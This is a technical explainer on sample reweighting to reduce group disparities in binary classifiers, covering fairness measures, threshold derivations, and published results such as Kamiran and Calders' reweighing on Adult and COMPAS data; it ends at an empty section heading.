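# Sample reweighting for group fairness: how training weights reduce disparities without changing the data or the model

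## Background: measuring group disparities and training with weights

Sample reweighting is a machine-learning technique for reducing differences in how a model's decisions affect groups of people, such as women and men. A developer assigns each training example a number, called the sample weight, that sets how much the model's error on that example counts during training. The records and the type of model stay the same. Most research on the technique concerns decisions with two possible outcomes, such as whether a bank grants a loan, a clinic refers a patient, or a court detains a defendant before trial.

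### Binary classifiers and their errors

A binary classifier takes the features of a case (income, age, test results) and predicts one of two labels, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The positive label usually stands for a repaid loan in lending data, a disease in medicine, and a new offence in criminal justice data, so "positive" does not always mean good. Most classifiers compute a score between 0 and 1 and predict positive when the score passes a threshold, often 0.5.

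Training is a search for parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, that make its average error on past records small. Write $\theta$ for the parameters, $x_i$ for the features of record $i$, $y_i$ for its label and $f_\theta(x_i)$ for its score. With $N$ records, the training loss is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a single record. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. A positive record with a score of 0.8 then adds 0.22 to the sum, and one with a score of 0.3 adds 1.20. Nothing in the formula refers to groups, so a model can reach a low average loss while doing badly on a small group.

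The sensitive attribute is the characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that defines the groups. Deleting it from the features often fails to prevent unequal treatment, because other features act as proxies that carry information about it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such proxies "redundant encodings". Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, found on real data that removing the attribute did not always remove the disparity, and named this the redlining effect.

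Groups also differ in their base rate, the share of members whose true label is positive (called prevalence in medicine). Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reported that 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in data from Broward County, Florida, reoffended. Such a difference affects nearly every comparison between groups, regardless of the classifier.

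Each prediction has one of four outcomes. A true positive is a positive case that the classifier predicts as positive, and a false negative is a positive case that it misses. A false positive is a negative case that it wrongly predicts as positive, and a true negative is a negative case that it gets right. Counting the four separately for each group gives all the numbers that the fairness measures below need. Take a population of 200 people in two groups of equal size:

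| | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (100 people) | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 50% |
| Group B (100 people) | 12 | 8 | 8 | 72 | 20% |

### Five measures of disparity

In the formulas, $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true label and $S$ the group.

**Demographic parity** holds when both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate:

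$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=B).$$

The classifier in the example predicts positive for 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, a gap of 30 percentage points. The formula does not use the true labels, which makes it attractive when those labels are not trusted. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) give recruiting and loan approval as cases where biased human decisions may have produced the recorded labels, in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*.

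The main objection to demographic parity is that it does not take true labels into account. Hardt and colleagues point out that a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages matched. They also note that a perfect classifier violates it whenever base rates differ. In the example, a perfect classifier would predict 50 positives in group A and 20 in group B, so the gap would still be 30 points. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of breast cancer, where equal rates of positive predictions for women and men would make little sense because women have a higher incidence.

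**False positive rate balance** compares only people whose true label is negative:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, S=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, S=B).$$

Group A has 10 false positives among 50 negatives, a false positive rate of 20%. Group B has 8 among 80, or 10%. The counts are similar, but the rates differ by 10 points because group A has fewer negatives. This gap matters most where a false positive does serious harm. The best-known example is COMPAS, a risk score that US courts have used for defendants. Chouldechova reports that ProPublica journalists found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated high-risk.

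**Equal opportunity**, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, compares only people whose true label is positive:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, S=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, S=B).$$

Their motivating case is a borrower who would repay and should have the same chance of a loan in either group. In the example, the true positive rate is 40 out of 50 in group A (80%) and 12 out of 20 in group B (60%), a gap of 20 points. The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, so its gap is also 20 points. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso et al., 2026) uses disease detection to show why such gaps matter. A test with a true positive rate of 90% in one group and 60% in another misses 10 of every 100 sick people in the first group and 40 in the second.

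**Equalised odds**, from the same paper by Hardt and colleagues, requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, S=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, S=B) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

Researchers combine the two gaps, 10 and 20 points, in different ways. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) averages their absolute values, which gives 15 points. *FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) averages the signed differences, which also gives 15, but only because group A has the higher rate in both cases. If group A's true positive rate were 10 points above group B's and its false positive rate 10 points below, the signed average would be zero even though equalised odds was violated. Yu and colleagues therefore treat a zero average as a partial condition.

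A perfect classifier always satisfies equalised odds, an advantage over demographic parity that both Hardt and colleagues and Yu and colleagues stress. But equalised odds depends on the recorded labels. If these are systematically wrong for one group (label bias), a gap of zero may only mean that the classifier reproduces the mistakes evenly.

**Error-rate balance**, finally, compares the overall share of wrong predictions:

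$$P(\hat{Y} \neq Y \mid S=A) = P(\hat{Y} \neq Y \mid S=B).$$

Group A has 20 errors per 100 people and group B has 16, a gap of 4 points. Group B fares slightly better by this measure, although the classifier misses 40% of group B's positive members and only 20% of group A's. The base rates explain this. A group's overall error equals its base rate times its false negative rate, plus the remaining share times its false positive rate. For group B that is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16. The high miss rate applies to only a fifth of the group, and the low false positive rate applies to everyone else. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) note in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* that analysts seldom use overall error because it treats a missed positive and a false alarm as equally bad.

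| Measure | Rate under comparison | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Positive predictions | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| False positive rate balance | False positives among true negatives and false positives | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Equal opportunity | True positives among all positives | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Equalised odds | Both of the rates above | 20% and 80% | 10% and 60% | 10 and 20 points |
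| Error-rate balance | Wrong predictions | 20% | 16% | 4 points |

The same classifier therefore shows a disparity of 4 to 30 points, and which group is worse off depends on the measure and on what a positive prediction leads to. If a positive prediction leads to a loan, group B is worse off on both the positive prediction rate and the true positive rate. If it leads to detention, the first concern is group A's 20% false positive rate. When base rates differ, a useful classifier generally cannot meet all five conditions at once.

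Some papers, including *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024), report ratios instead of differences. Dividing group B's rate by group A's gives 0.4 for positive predictions, 0.5 for false positives, 0.75 for true positives and 0.8 for overall error. The choice affects how severe a disparity looks, especially when both rates are small. For example, if the rates are 2% for group A and 1% for group B, the difference is one percentage point and the ratio is 0.5.

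### Differences in terminology

Papers use different names for the same measure, so comparing them by name alone can mislead. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) calls false positive rate balance "predictive equality", and *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* also lists it as "equal mis-opportunity". *Toward a Fairness-Aware Scoring System for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) calls equal overall error "accuracy parity", while Berk and colleagues call it "overall accuracy equality". Chouldechova uses "error rate balance" for equal false positive and equal false negative rates, which is equalised odds under the definitions above.

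"Equal opportunity" is the term most likely to mislead, and only a paper's formula reliably shows what it means there. Hardt and colleagues define it as equal true positive rates. Yang and colleagues define "equality of opportunity" as equal false positive rates, and *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) attributes that definition to Hardt and colleagues. Berk and colleagues suggest how the switch can arise. Hardt and colleagues were concerned with people who have the desirable outcome, whom they labelled 1. In data on reoffending, 1 usually marks the undesirable outcome, so the people with the desirable one are the negatives, and equal opportunity for them means equal false positive rates. This doesn't seem to explain the usage in *IFFair*, where the favourable labels include good credit and an income above $50,000.

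### Training with weights

Reweighting changes the training loss in one place. Each record's loss gets a non-negative factor $w_i$, its sample weight:

$$L_w(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

When every weight is 1, the weighted loss equals the ordinary loss. A weight of 0 drops a record from training. A weight of 2 on the positive record with a score of 0.3 raises its contribution to the loss from 1.20 to 2.41, so raising that score during training reduces the loss by twice as much.

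Many methods give the same weight to every record in a cell, which is the set of records that share a group and a label. The example population has four cells: 50 positives and 50 negatives in group A, and 20 positives and 80 negatives in group B. These methods therefore need only four weights for all 200 people. Kamiran and Calders calculate the four weights from the counts of groups and labels, a method they call reweighing. Other methods set a separate weight for each record.

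Reweighting changes only how much each record influences training and, through that, the parameters the model learns. The records, their features and labels, and the model's architecture stay fixed. The learned decision boundary, which is the line between cases the model predicts as positive and as negative, does move, because otherwise no prediction would change. Yang and colleagues say their weighting method leaves decision boundaries unmodified, which is true in the sense that nobody adjusts the boundary by hand after training.

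Weights are used only during training. Kamiran and Calders weight the training data but evaluate the classifier on unmodified test records. They also want the classifier to work without the sensitive attribute at prediction time, because an organisation may be legally accountable for decisions that use it. The developer still needs the attribute to compute the weights and to measure the gaps in testing. A weighted loss can be used whether or not the model takes the attribute as an input. Yu and colleagues, for example, weight by cell and keep the attribute as a feature.

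Reweighting requires a learning algorithm that accepts weights. For algorithms that do not, Kamiran and Calders propose sampling instead, in which the developer duplicates records from some cells and leaves out records from others until the proportions match.

Surveys group methods for reducing disparities by the stage at which they intervene. Pre-processing changes the training data or its distribution before training, in-processing changes the training procedure, and post-processing adjusts a trained model's predictions, for instance by moving thresholds. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) reviewed 341 publications and counted 123 that used pre-processing, 212 that used in-processing and 56 that used post-processing, with 70 using more than one. Reweighting methods appear in the first two groups. Weights that depend only on counts in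 the data, like those of Kamiran and Calders, are generally classed as pre-processing. Weights that depend on a model's behaviour are harder to classify. For example, Hort and colleagues list Li and Liu's method, which sets a weight for each record, as pre-processing, while Yu and colleagues list it as in-processing because it tunes the weights toward a chosen fairness measure on a validation set.

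## What a weight does inside training

A sample weight acts on training through the gradient. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which small changes to the parameters raise the loss fastest. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a classifier, moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, again and again. With weights, one step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

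where $\alpha$ is the step size. Each weight multiplies the gradient of its own record, so it makes that record's push on the parameters stronger or weaker but never changes its direction.

The size of the push is easiest to see in logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds the results to get the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and converts the log-odds into a score $p$. Under cross-entropy, the derivative of a record's loss with respect to its log-odds is the score minus the label. A positive record with a score of 0.3 has a derivative of −0.7, so it pushes its log-odds up with a strength of 0.7. A negative record with the same score pushes its log-odds down with a strength of 0.3. Giving the positive record a weight of 2 doubles its strength to 1.4.

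Training settles where the examples' weighted gradients sum to zero. For a model that gives everyone the same score $p$, this means $\sum_i w_i(p - y_i) = 0$, so $p = \sum_i w_i y_i / \sum_i w_i$, the weighted share of positives. In a group with 20 positives and 80 negatives, equal weights give $p = 0.2$. Raising the weight of every positive to 4 while leaving the negatives at 1 gives $p = 80/160 = 0.5$, the same score an unweighted model would reach on 80 positives and 80 negatives.

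### A different target population

In that example, the weighted model learned about a population that nobody had sampled. The same holds for any set of weights, as Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, prove in one line. Suppose the records $z$ come from a distribution $P$ and the developer wants a low loss in a population $Q$. If each record has the weight $Q(z)/P(z)$, then

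$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[w(z)\,\ell(z)\big] = \sum_z P(z)\,\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)}\,\ell(z) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(z)\big].$$

The proof requires every kind of case in $Q$ to have some chance of appearing in the sample, because no weight can add cases that $P$ never produces.

Cortes and colleagues use the result to correct a skewed sample, so their $Q$ is a real population. In fairness work, $Q$ is often hypothetical, such as a population in which women and men repay loans equally often. When all records in a cell share one weight, $Q$ differs from $P$ only in the sizes of the cells. The mix of features inside each cell stays the same.

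A weight can also represent how serious an error is. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) uses a 2003 result by Zadrozny and colleagues that the classifier with the lowest error in the reweighted population has the lowest expected cost in the original one. A weight of 3 on positives therefore has the same mathematical effect whether it means that positives are three times as common or that missing one is three times as serious.

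### From cell weights to group thresholds

Suppose that the weights depend only on the group $a$ and the label $y$, and that the model takes the group as an input. Write $w(a,y)$ for the weight of a cell and $\eta_a(x)$ for the true probability that a member of group $a$ with features $x$ is positive. Among such people, each positive counts $w(a,1)$ times and each negative $w(a,0)$ times, so the probability in the weighted population is

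$$\tilde\eta_a(x) = \frac{w(a,1)\,\eta_a(x)}{w(a,1)\,\eta_a(x) + w(a,0)\,\big(1-\eta_a(x)\big)}.$$

The most accurate classifier possible, known as the Bayes-optimal classifier, predicts positive when this probability exceeds one half. That happens when $w(a,1)\,\eta_a(x) > w(a,0)\,(1-\eta_a(x))$, or, after rearranging, when

$$\eta_a(x) > \frac{w(a,0)}{w(a,0)+w(a,1)}.$$

The right-hand side is a fixed number for each group, so cell weights act as group-specific thresholds on the true probability, even though the cut-off on the model's score stays at 0.5.

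For example, a group has 100 people, 20 of them positive, who fall into three bands according to their features. Each negative has a weight of 1.

| Band | People | Positives | True probability | Weighted probability, positives × 2 | Weighted probability, positives × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 3 | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| Middle | 30 | 9 | 30% | 46% | 56% |
| High | 10 | 8 | 80% | 89% | 92% |

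With equal weights, the best classifier predicts positive only for the high band. It finds 8 of the 20 positives and makes 2 false positives. A weight of 2 on positives lowers the threshold to 1/3, but nobody has a true probability between 1/3 and 1/2, so no prediction changes. A weight of 3 lowers it to 1/4, and the classifier now predicts positive for the middle band too, since its 9 positives count as 27 against 21 negatives. The true positive rate rises from 40% to 85% and the false positive rate from 2.5% to 29%. Total errors rise from 14 to 26. On coarse data like this, a gradual change in the weights can have no effect at first and then change the predictions for many people at once.

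A group's threshold depends only on the ratio of the weights on its two labels. If both labels have the same weight, the threshold is one half, whether that weight is 1 or 50. Giving every record from a disadvantaged group the same larger weight therefore changes nothing, given enough data, for an unrestricted model that takes the group as an input. It can still help a model that is too simple to fit both groups, or one trained on few examples from the smaller group.

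Weighting adds the same amount, $\log\frac{w(a,1)}{w(a,0)}$, to the log-odds of everyone in the group. In the example, a weight of 3 adds 1.10. The scores then no longer estimate the true probability. A person in the middle band has a 30% chance of being positive but gets a score of 56%. A developer who also needs accurate probabilities has to subtract the shift from the log-odds.

### Which thresholds are best

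The link between costs and thresholds is older than research on algorithmic fairness. Elkan showed in 2001 that if a false positive costs $c$ and a false negative costs $1-c$, the best classifier predicts positive when the true probability exceeds $c$. Menon and Williamson connected this to fairness in *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) by showing that a common disparity measure is a kind of error cost.

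Menon and Williamson start from the fact that a gap in positive predictions lets an observer guess people's group. In the 200-person example from the background section, the classifier predicts positive for 50% of group A and 20% of group B. An observer who guesses "group A" after every positive prediction, and "group B" otherwise, is wrong about 50% of group A and 20% of group B. The average of those error rates is 0.35, and one minus twice that average is 0.30, which equals the demographic parity gap. Accuracy and fairness can then both be written as sums of weighted errors, so finding the best compromise between them is a cost-sensitive classification problem. When the group is an input, their solution has one constant threshold per group.

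Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, work out those thresholds explicitly and turn them into recipes for training. Let $H_a$ be the threshold for group $a$ in the most accurate classifier that keeps the disparity below a chosen cap, and let $p_{a,y}$ be the share of the population in each cell. Now build a second population with the cell shares

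$$\tilde p_{a,1} = c_a\,(1-H_a)\,p_{a,1}, \qquad \tilde p_{a,0} = c_a\,H_a\,p_{a,0},$$

where the constants $c_a$ make the four shares add up to one. Their theorem is that the ordinary best classifier for this second population, without any fairness constraint, is the best fair classifier for the original one. A companion theorem gives the same result for costs, with a weight of $1-H_a$ on positives and $H_a$ on negatives. Those weights fit the identity above, because $H_a/(H_a + 1 - H_a) = H_a$. The harder part of the proof is showing that the best fair classifier has one threshold per group in the first place. Zeng and colleagues do this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about optimal statistical tests.

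For demographic parity, the thresholds are $\frac12 + \frac{t}{2p_a}$ in the group with more positive predictions and $\frac12 - \frac{t}{2p_a}$ in the other, where $p_a$ is the group's share of the population and $t$ sets the strength of the correction. If the group with more positive predictions makes up 80% of the population and $t = 0.08$, its threshold rises to 0.55 and the smaller group's falls to 0.30. The smaller group's threshold moves four times as far because the group is a quarter of the size. The right $t$ depends on how the true probabilities are distributed, so the developer has to search for it, but the search is simple because the signed gap never increases as $t$ rises.

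The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The sensitive attribute has two values, and the classifier takes it as an input.
- The disparity measure is "bilinear". It is a weighted sum of the classifier's predictions, in which each person's coefficient is a linear function of that person's true probability. The gaps for demographic parity, equal opportunity and false positive rate balance all qualify.
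- The true probabilities have a continuous distribution, so almost nobody sits exactly on a threshold. Otherwise the best classifier may have to decide some cases at random.
- The distribution of features inside each cell stays as it was.

It also describes a whole population and an unrestricted classifier, so results on finite data will differ. Zeng and colleagues tested their weighted method in a simulation with 10,000 training records and logistic regression. With a target of zero for the demographic parity gap, the average gap was 1.3 points and accuracy was 72.2%, against a theoretical best of 72.7%. On the COMPAS data, with a small neural network, the gap was 3.4 points for a target of zero and 8.7 points for a target of 6.

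### When the group is not an input

A model that does not take the group as an input gives the same score to everyone with the same features $x$, even if the developer used the groups to set the weights. Its best decision is to predict positive when

$$\sum_a w(a,1)\,P(S=a, Y=1 \mid x) \;>\; \sum_a w(a,0)\,P(S=a, Y=0 \mid x).$$

The threshold on the true probability has the same form as before, with average weights in place of the cell weights. If $W_1(x)$ is the average weight of positives with features $x$ and $W_0(x)$ is the average weight of negatives with those features, the threshold is $W_0(x)/(W_0(x)+W_1(x))$. It varies from person to person, depending on how common each group is among people with the same features.

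Suppose that positives in group B have a weight of 3, everyone else has a weight of 1, and people with certain features have a 0.3 probability of being positive in either group. If 90% of these people belong to group B, the average weight of their positives is 2.8 and the threshold is 0.26, so they all get a positive prediction, including the 10% from group A. If only 10% belong to group B, the average weight is 1.2 and the threshold is 0.45, so they all get a negative prediction, including those from group B. The prediction changes from negative to positive when group B's share passes two-thirds.

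The shift therefore depends on features that act as proxies for group membership. It also applies to members of group A who resemble group B, such as people who live in the same district, but not to members of group B who don't resemble the rest of their group. If the features carried no information about group membership, everyone's threshold would move by the same rule and the weights could not target anyone. The group-specific thresholds would return if the features identified the group perfectly.

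Menon and Williamson's best classifier for demographic parity has the same structure. In a symmetric version, the threshold at $x$ is $\frac12 + \lambda\,(q(x) - \frac12)$, where $q(x)$ is the probability that a person with features $x$ belongs to the favoured group, the one with more positive predictions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\lambda = 0.2$, thresholds run from 0.4 for people almost certainly in the other group to 0.6 for people almost certainly in the favoured group. Four constant cell weights produce exactly this rule: 0.4 for positives and 0.6 for negatives in the favoured group, and the reverse in the other. The developer does not need to estimate $q(x)$, because training averages the weights over the groups at each $x$.

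*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) extends the analysis to several attributes at once, such as race and sex. Its correction at $x$ is a weighted sum over all combinations of group and label. Each term is the probability that a person with features $x$ belongs to that combination, divided by the combination's share of the population. The training method uses costs that differ from person to person, so it requires estimates of these probabilities. Without the attributes as inputs, the method performed noticeably worse on COMPAS than on the larger Adult census data. Yang, Huang and Chang suspect that COMPAS has too few records for good estimates.

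Evidence from models that take the group as an input may therefore not apply to models that don't. Ionescu and colleagues give this warning about their own tests of reweighing on simulated data. Their other features were independent of the group, so the models could tell the groups apart only through the group variable. Clinical models often leave out race, and the effect of weighting then depends on which proxies for race remain among the inputs.

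### Why real models follow the weights only partly

The threshold identity describes the best possible classifier, which a real model may not be able to represent. Logistic regression with the group as an input is a favourable case, because the weights add a constant to each group's log-odds and the group's coefficient can absorb it. Ionescu and colleagues note that the fitted model matches the identity exactly only in large samples, and only if it is correctly specified and has no penalty on its coefficients. If a model has one straight boundary for everyone, that boundary has to be a compromise between the groups. A group's overall weight then matters as well, because increasing it moves the shared boundary towards the position that fits that group best.

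Regularisation limits the effect further. It adds a penalty on large coefficients to the loss, usually to stop a model from fitting noise. Cortes and colleagues prove a bound for a family of such methods that includes support vector machines. When the weights change, the loss on any single case can change by at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2\kappa^2}{2\lambda}\,\sum_i |w_i - w_i'|,$$

where $w$ and $w'$ are the old and new weights, each scaled to sum to one, $\lambda$ is now the strength of the penalty, and $\sigma$ and $\kappa$ are constants that depend on the loss and the features. Doubling the penalty halves the bound. This is a ceiling, so the actual change may be much smaller. The penalty also makes the overall scale of the weights matter: if a developer multiplies every weight by 10 and leaves the penalty alone, the penalty becomes ten times weaker relative to the errors. Scaling the weights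 to an average of 1 avoids this. Large neural networks can lose the effect of weights for a different reason, which a later section explains.

### The cost in effective sample size

Unequal weights also make the results noisier, because a few heavy records dominate the average. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave the standard measure of this loss, the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

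The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals the number of records when all weights are equal. In the three-band example, 20 positives have a weight of 3 and 80 negatives have a weight of 1, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 140²/260, or about 75. The weighted average is roughly as noisy as an unweighted average over 75 people. If the positives have a weight of 10 instead, $n_{\text{eff}}$ falls to about 38. Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the quantity being averaged. Cell weights depend on the label, so the formula is only a rough guide here.

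All records in a cell have the same weight, so the cell's effective size is just its number of records. If a cell contains five people, a weight of 20 makes them count as much as 100 people with a weight of 1. But the model still has only five examples of such people to learn from, and anything unusual about those five also counts 20 times.

### Which learners accept weights

Cortes and colleagues list decision trees, logistic regression, AdaBoost, support vector machines and kernel ridge regression among the algorithms that accept weights directly. A decision tree adds up weights where it would otherwise count records. Standard nearest neighbours, by contrast, predicts the majority label among the most similar training records and does not minimise a loss that weights could multiply. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) restricts its experiments to classifiers that support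 weights.

*Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360* (Hastings Blow, Qian and colleagues, 2023) compares five learners before and after weighting. It uses AI Fairness 360, an open-source library of fairness tools, on the Adult data (predicting an income above $50,000) and COMPAS. The results for sex on Adult are below. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates.

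| Learner | Gap in positive predictions, before | After | Balanced accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 36 points | 19 points | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 34 points | 9 points | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Nearest neighbours | 40 points | 40 points | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Logistic regression | 36 points | 7 points | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Random forest | 38 points | 14 points | 0.75 | 0.73 |

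Hastings Blow and colleagues conclude that weighting works mainly for decision trees, whose gaps in true and false positive rates fell to zero. This is weak evidence because the tree's balanced accuracy also rose to 1.0 in all four comparisons, which suggests that they tested it on its training data. A model that makes no errors has no gaps in error rates between groups, and its remaining gap in positive predictions is the difference in base rates.

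The nearest-neighbours result is more believable on Adult, where nothing changed, as expected from a learner that ignores weights. But on COMPAS, the nearest-neighbours gap by race grew from 21 to 34 points. Ignored weights cannot explain this, so some other step in the experiment probably differed. The logistic regression results by race on Adult are also doubtful, since they are almost identical to those for nearest neighbours.

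Ionescu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using 3,000 simulated datasets and separate test records. They gave the same weights to six learners. In a small group with a low base rate, weighting cut the false negative rate by 11.2 points in plain logistic regression and 10.9 in a small neural network, but by only 7.5 in a random forest, 5.4 in gradient boosting and 4.3 in a decision tree. The reductions differed partly because the tree-based models had smaller gaps between the groups before weighting.

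## Weights from group and label counts, for demographic parity

Reweighing needs only a count of the records for each combination of group and label, so a developer can compute the weights before training any model. Toon Calders, Faisal Kamiran and Mykola Pechenizkiy proposed the method in *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), and Kamiran and Calders later described it in full. The method aims for demographic parity. Its weights make group and label statistically independent in the training data, in the hope that the trained model will predict positive at the same rate in every group.

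### The formula

If group and label were independent, a cell's share of the records would equal the group's share multiplied by the label's share. The weight is that expected share divided by the observed share:

$$w(a,y) = \frac{P(S=a)\,P(Y=y)}{P(S=a,\,Y=y)} = \frac{n_a\, n_y}{N\, n_{a,y}},$$

where $n_a$ is the number of records in group $a$, $n_y$ the number with label $y$, and $n_{a,y}$ the number with both. The algorithm computes this once per cell, attaches the result to every record in the cell, and trains an ordinary classifier on the weighted records.

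Kamiran and Calders illustrate the weighting with ten job applicants, five women and five men. The employer accepted two of the women and four of the men, a gap of 40 percentage points. Half of the applicants are women and six of the ten were accepted, so if acceptance were independent of sex, we would expect 10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3 accepted women. There are only two, so each gets a weight of 3/2.

| Cell | Applicants | Weight | Weighted count |
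|---|---|---|---|
| Women, accepted | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Men, accepted | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Both groups now have a weighted acceptance rate of 3 out of 5, so the gap is zero. The weights close the gap in any dataset without empty cells, because multiplying a cell's count by its weight gives $n_a n_y / N$, so every group has the overall base rate. The weighted group sizes and total number of positives equal the original counts.

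### What the weights do to each group's threshold

If $\pi$ is the overall base rate and $\pi_a$ is the base rate of group $a$, the formula shortens to $w(a,1) = \pi/\pi_a$ for positives and $w(a,0) = (1-\pi)/(1-\pi_a)$ for negatives. In the 200-person population from the background section, $\pi$ is 70/200, or 35%.

| Cell | Records | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive | 50 | 0.7 | 35 |
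| Group A, negative | 50 | 1.3 | 65 |
| Group B, positive | 20 | 1.75 | 35 |
| Group B, negative | 80 | 0.8125 | 65 |

For a model that takes the group as an input, these weights set the threshold on the true probability at 1.3/(1.3 + 0.7) = 0.65 in group A and 0.8125/(0.8125 + 1.75) ≈ 0.32 in group B. The squared weights sum to about 223, so by Kish's formula the effective sample size is 200²/223, or about 179. The weights increase noise only modestly because none of them is extreme.

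The shift in each group's log-odds has a simple form:

$$\log\frac{w(a,1)}{w(a,0)} = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} - \log\frac{\pi_a}{1-\pi_a}.$$

The weights shift the log-odds of each group's members by the overall log-odds minus the group's own. In the example, the overall log-odds are −0.62. Group A's are 0, so its members' log-odds move down by 0.62. Group B's are −1.39, so its members' log-odds move up by 0.77.

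In effect, the weights make each prediction relative to the person's own group. The best classifier predicts positive when a person's odds are more than $(1-\pi)/\pi$ times their group's average odds. This factor is the same for both groups, here 130/70 or 1.86. A member of group B with a 40% chance of being positive is predicted positive, since their odds of 0.67 are 2.7 times the group's 0.25, while a member of group A with the same chance is predicted negative.

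The group and label counts determine both thresholds, and the method has no setting to strengthen or weaken the correction. This makes it easy to use, but the thresholds cannot adapt to how well the features predict the label. The optimal thresholds of Zeng and colleagues do adapt, so a developer has to search for them.

### Results on census data

Kamiran and Calders tested reweighing on the Census Income data, which other papers call Adult. It has 48,842 records, 32,650 of men and 16,192 of women. The share of people with a high income is 19.45 percentage points larger among men. A decision tree trained on the unweighted data had a gap of 16.48 points in its predictions, and 16.65 points without sex as an input.

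Kamiran and Calders used ten-fold cross-validation in their tests. They split the data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set once. They weighted only the training parts. The learners were a decision tree, naive Bayes, and nearest neighbours with one, three or seven neighbours, all with default settings. Nearest neighbours can use weights by counting each neighbour's vote in proportion to its weight.

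The paper reports its reweighing results in charts and short remarks, without a table. Kamiran and Calders write that the gap always fell after pre-processing and that reweighing kept accuracy high. They also write that reweighing gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and disparity than massaging, their method of changing labels. The accuracy chart covers only 79% to 87%, so differences that look large may be only one or two percentage points.

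The exact figures in the text are for preferential sampling, a different method that duplicates and drops records near the decision boundary. It reduced the decision tree's gap from 16.48 to 3.32 points and the tree's accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%. These figures are not evidence for reweighing, which did less well in the overall comparison.

Results were very similar whether or not the classifiers could use sex at prediction time, probably because the data include relationship type, with values such as "husband" and "wife". This feature is such a strong proxy for sex that the model can apply nearly the same group-specific thresholds without using sex directly.

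Kamiran and Calders also concluded that pre-processing works better with unstable learners, such as decision trees, whose output is sensitive to small changes in the training data. Later work confirms that the learner matters. In *Through the Data Management Lens*, Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2021) combined several pre-processing methods, including a resampling version of reweighing, with five learners on the Adult data. The balance between accuracy and fairness varied considerably, and they advise tuning each learner's settings on the repaired data. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a benchmark on privacy-protected synthetic data, found reweighing the most reliable pre-processing method in one setting, with the boosted-tree learner XGBoost.

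Reweighing was also fairly robust to errors in the training data. Islam and colleagues corrupted the COMPAS training records of 50% of African-American defendants and 10% of the others, for instance by swapping age with the number of prior convictions. Accuracy fell by a further 2 to 4% under reweighing, compared with 5 to 10% under most pre-processing and in-processing methods. One reason may be that errors in the features don't change the cell counts or the weights computed from them, although errors in the recorded group or label do.

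The formula removes the whole difference in base rates, which Kamiran and Calders acknowledge can be too strict. In their example, a car insurer bases its decisions on past accidents. If men have had more accidents, the insurer will turn down more men than women, and the accident record explains the difference. On the Adult dataset, Islam and colleagues found that most of the effect of sex on income ran through features such as education, occupation and working hours. The four counts in the formula are not enough to determine whether differences in such features justify a gap.

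### Why balanced training data can still give unequal predictions

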